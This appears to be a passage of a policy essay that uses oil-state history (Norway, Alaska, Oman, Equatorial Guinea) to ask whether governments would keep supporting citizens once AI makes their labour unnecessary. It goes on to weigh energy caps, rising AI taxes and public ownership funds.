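When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and an active press. Its oil fund, which helps pay for public services, was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already fairly democratic. If AI wealth has a similar effect, a country needs good institutions before the money arrives.

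Alaska gives residents some of its oil money directly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from it. When politicians asked in 1999 to use some of the fund's earnings for the state budget, more than 80 percent of voters said no. But the constitution protects only the fund, not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

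Neither case explains why a dictator would share. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two dictatorships with about $8,000 of resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

In 1968 Oman's Sultan Said devoted 75 percent of his budget to defense and about 2 percent to health and education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." But leftist rebels in the south had begun seeking control of the whole country, and by 1970 a second group was organizing in the north. That July, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British help and began to spend the oil money on public services. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the army also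 kept growing.

Eibl and Hertog then looked at countries around the world and found that oil states facing an organized mass movement to take over the government did more for their people over the next 15 years. Secondary school enrollment, for instance, was 15 percentage points higher than in similar oil states without such a movement. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because a ruler can't easily buy off people who want to leave, and often punishes their region instead.

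Oman's rulers did not need educated workers to get their oil money. They shared it because they feared losing power, which suggests that people can have leverage even when the government doesn't depend on their labor. But AI could take away this leverage too. Drago and Laine expect AI to let rulers detect nearly every serious threat and put down uprisings with drones. They also doubt that concessions made out of fear would last once the danger had passed.

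Eibl and Hertog find that welfare programs usually survive once they exist, partly because the opposition can rally people against cuts. This protects people only as long as rulers have to worry about organized opposition.

How much a government shares may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) shows that giving away a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent violent conflict, while giving away a small part can provoke it. Payments to individuals prevent conflict better than transfers to local governments. AI owners might therefore fail to keep the peace if they paid only a small dividend.

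### Do rights outlast the reasons for them?

Democracies already support many people whose labor they don't need. Rich countries spend an average of nearly 8 percent of their national income on public pensions, though retired people neither work nor serve in the military. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. This is the best evidence that people could protect themselves through elections after losing their jobs to AI.

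Retired people are an imperfect test of whether people whose labor is not needed can still make governments act. Workers have reasons to pay for pensions, because retired people are their parents and they expect to be old one day themselves, but AI owners would not expect to become poor. A government that supports the old also still depends on the young, who could strike or rebel if it stopped holding elections.

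Courts and constitutions change slowly, but an institution can lose its power without being abolished. The British monarch still has to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could end up the same way. People would keep voting, but politicians would leave more and more decisions to AI systems that few voters could understand or challenge.

Competition between countries could weaken rights too. Drago and Laine argue that governments have treated people well since the Industrial Revolution partly because free and educated populations made their countries richer and stronger. If a country that spent everything on AI became more powerful than one that supported its people, the second country's government might feel forced to copy the first. That pressure would take time to have an effect, and voters could resist it, but it would persist.

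Another reply is that AI could make everyone so rich that even selfish owners would hardly notice the cost of keeping other people alive. If income averaged $1 million per person, giving everyone $10,000 would cost 1 percent of total income. Drago and Laine answer that greed and competition have no natural limit. Equatorial Guinea's rulers mostly didn't help their people, even though they could have done so cheaply.

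The reply also depends on necessities staying cheap. In the earlier example, ten people need 200 of the 1,000 kWh for sale. If AI earns $10 from each kWh, leaving them that much costs AI owners and energy sellers $2,000 a day. If AI earns $20, the cost rises to $4,000, which is still a fifth of what all the energy could earn. That share falls only if AI expands the supply of energy. With 10,000 kWh for sale, people would need 2 percent.

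### Acting while people still have leverage

If people are likely to have less power later, they should try to secure a share of AI's income now. They need more than a promise, because a promise could be broken once they have less power. European elites had to give poorer people the vote, and not just money, for the same reason.

People may see little need for protection while they are best able to demand it. In Korinek and Suh's simulation with a fixed resource, wages rise for about ten years before they start to fall. Workers would be valuable and well paid for most of that time, and few people would believe politicians who warned of destitution.

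A government could already pass a law that reserved enough energy for households and let AI use the rest, though a stricter cap would be premature while data centers use so little of the world's energy. AI companies would have little reason to fight a limit that did not yet affect them. As AI became more valuable, they would lose more money for each kWh they gave up, so they would have much more reason to fight the limit, and it would be harder to defend by the time people needed it.

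Heavy taxes on AI investment could do harm now, because AI still makes many workers more productive. A government could instead start with a low rate that rises automatically as labor's share of income falls. Its tax collectors would then learn to measure AI profits before it needed the money. Legislators could still repeal the increase, but AI companies would have to persuade them to do so openly, which is harder than persuading them not to raise a tax.

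Delay hurts public funds the most because they take time to grow. Under the gradual share tax described earlier, which gives the public 2 percent of private owners' remaining stake each year, a fund would own only 18 percent of AI companies after ten years. If a country waited until wages were falling to start a fund, people might go without for a decade before it was large enough to support them. Alaska's experience suggests protecting the payments as well as the fund, and paying everyone directly from the start so that voters have a reason to defend the fund.

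Those who doubt that governments will keep serving people think such ownership claims might not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who owned much of the country and still lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. People who own part of today's AI companies could similarly lose out to newer companies. Property also depends on courts and police, which a government could turn against owners it no longer needed.

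Drago and Laine want better democratic institutions too, but argue that these won't last unless people remain economically useful. They therefore propose building AI that helps people do more, works for individual users and isn't controlled by a few companies or governments. They have since started a company to develop such AI. They also oppose putting AI under central control to make it safe, because whoever ran it could become a dictator. An energy cap that relied on electricity meters would raise this worry less than one that required a government to supervise every chip.

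Giving everyone their own AI would help for as long as people working with AI can do things that AI can't do alone. If AI eventually does just as well without people, the plan could still provide an income, but governments would no longer need anyone's labor.
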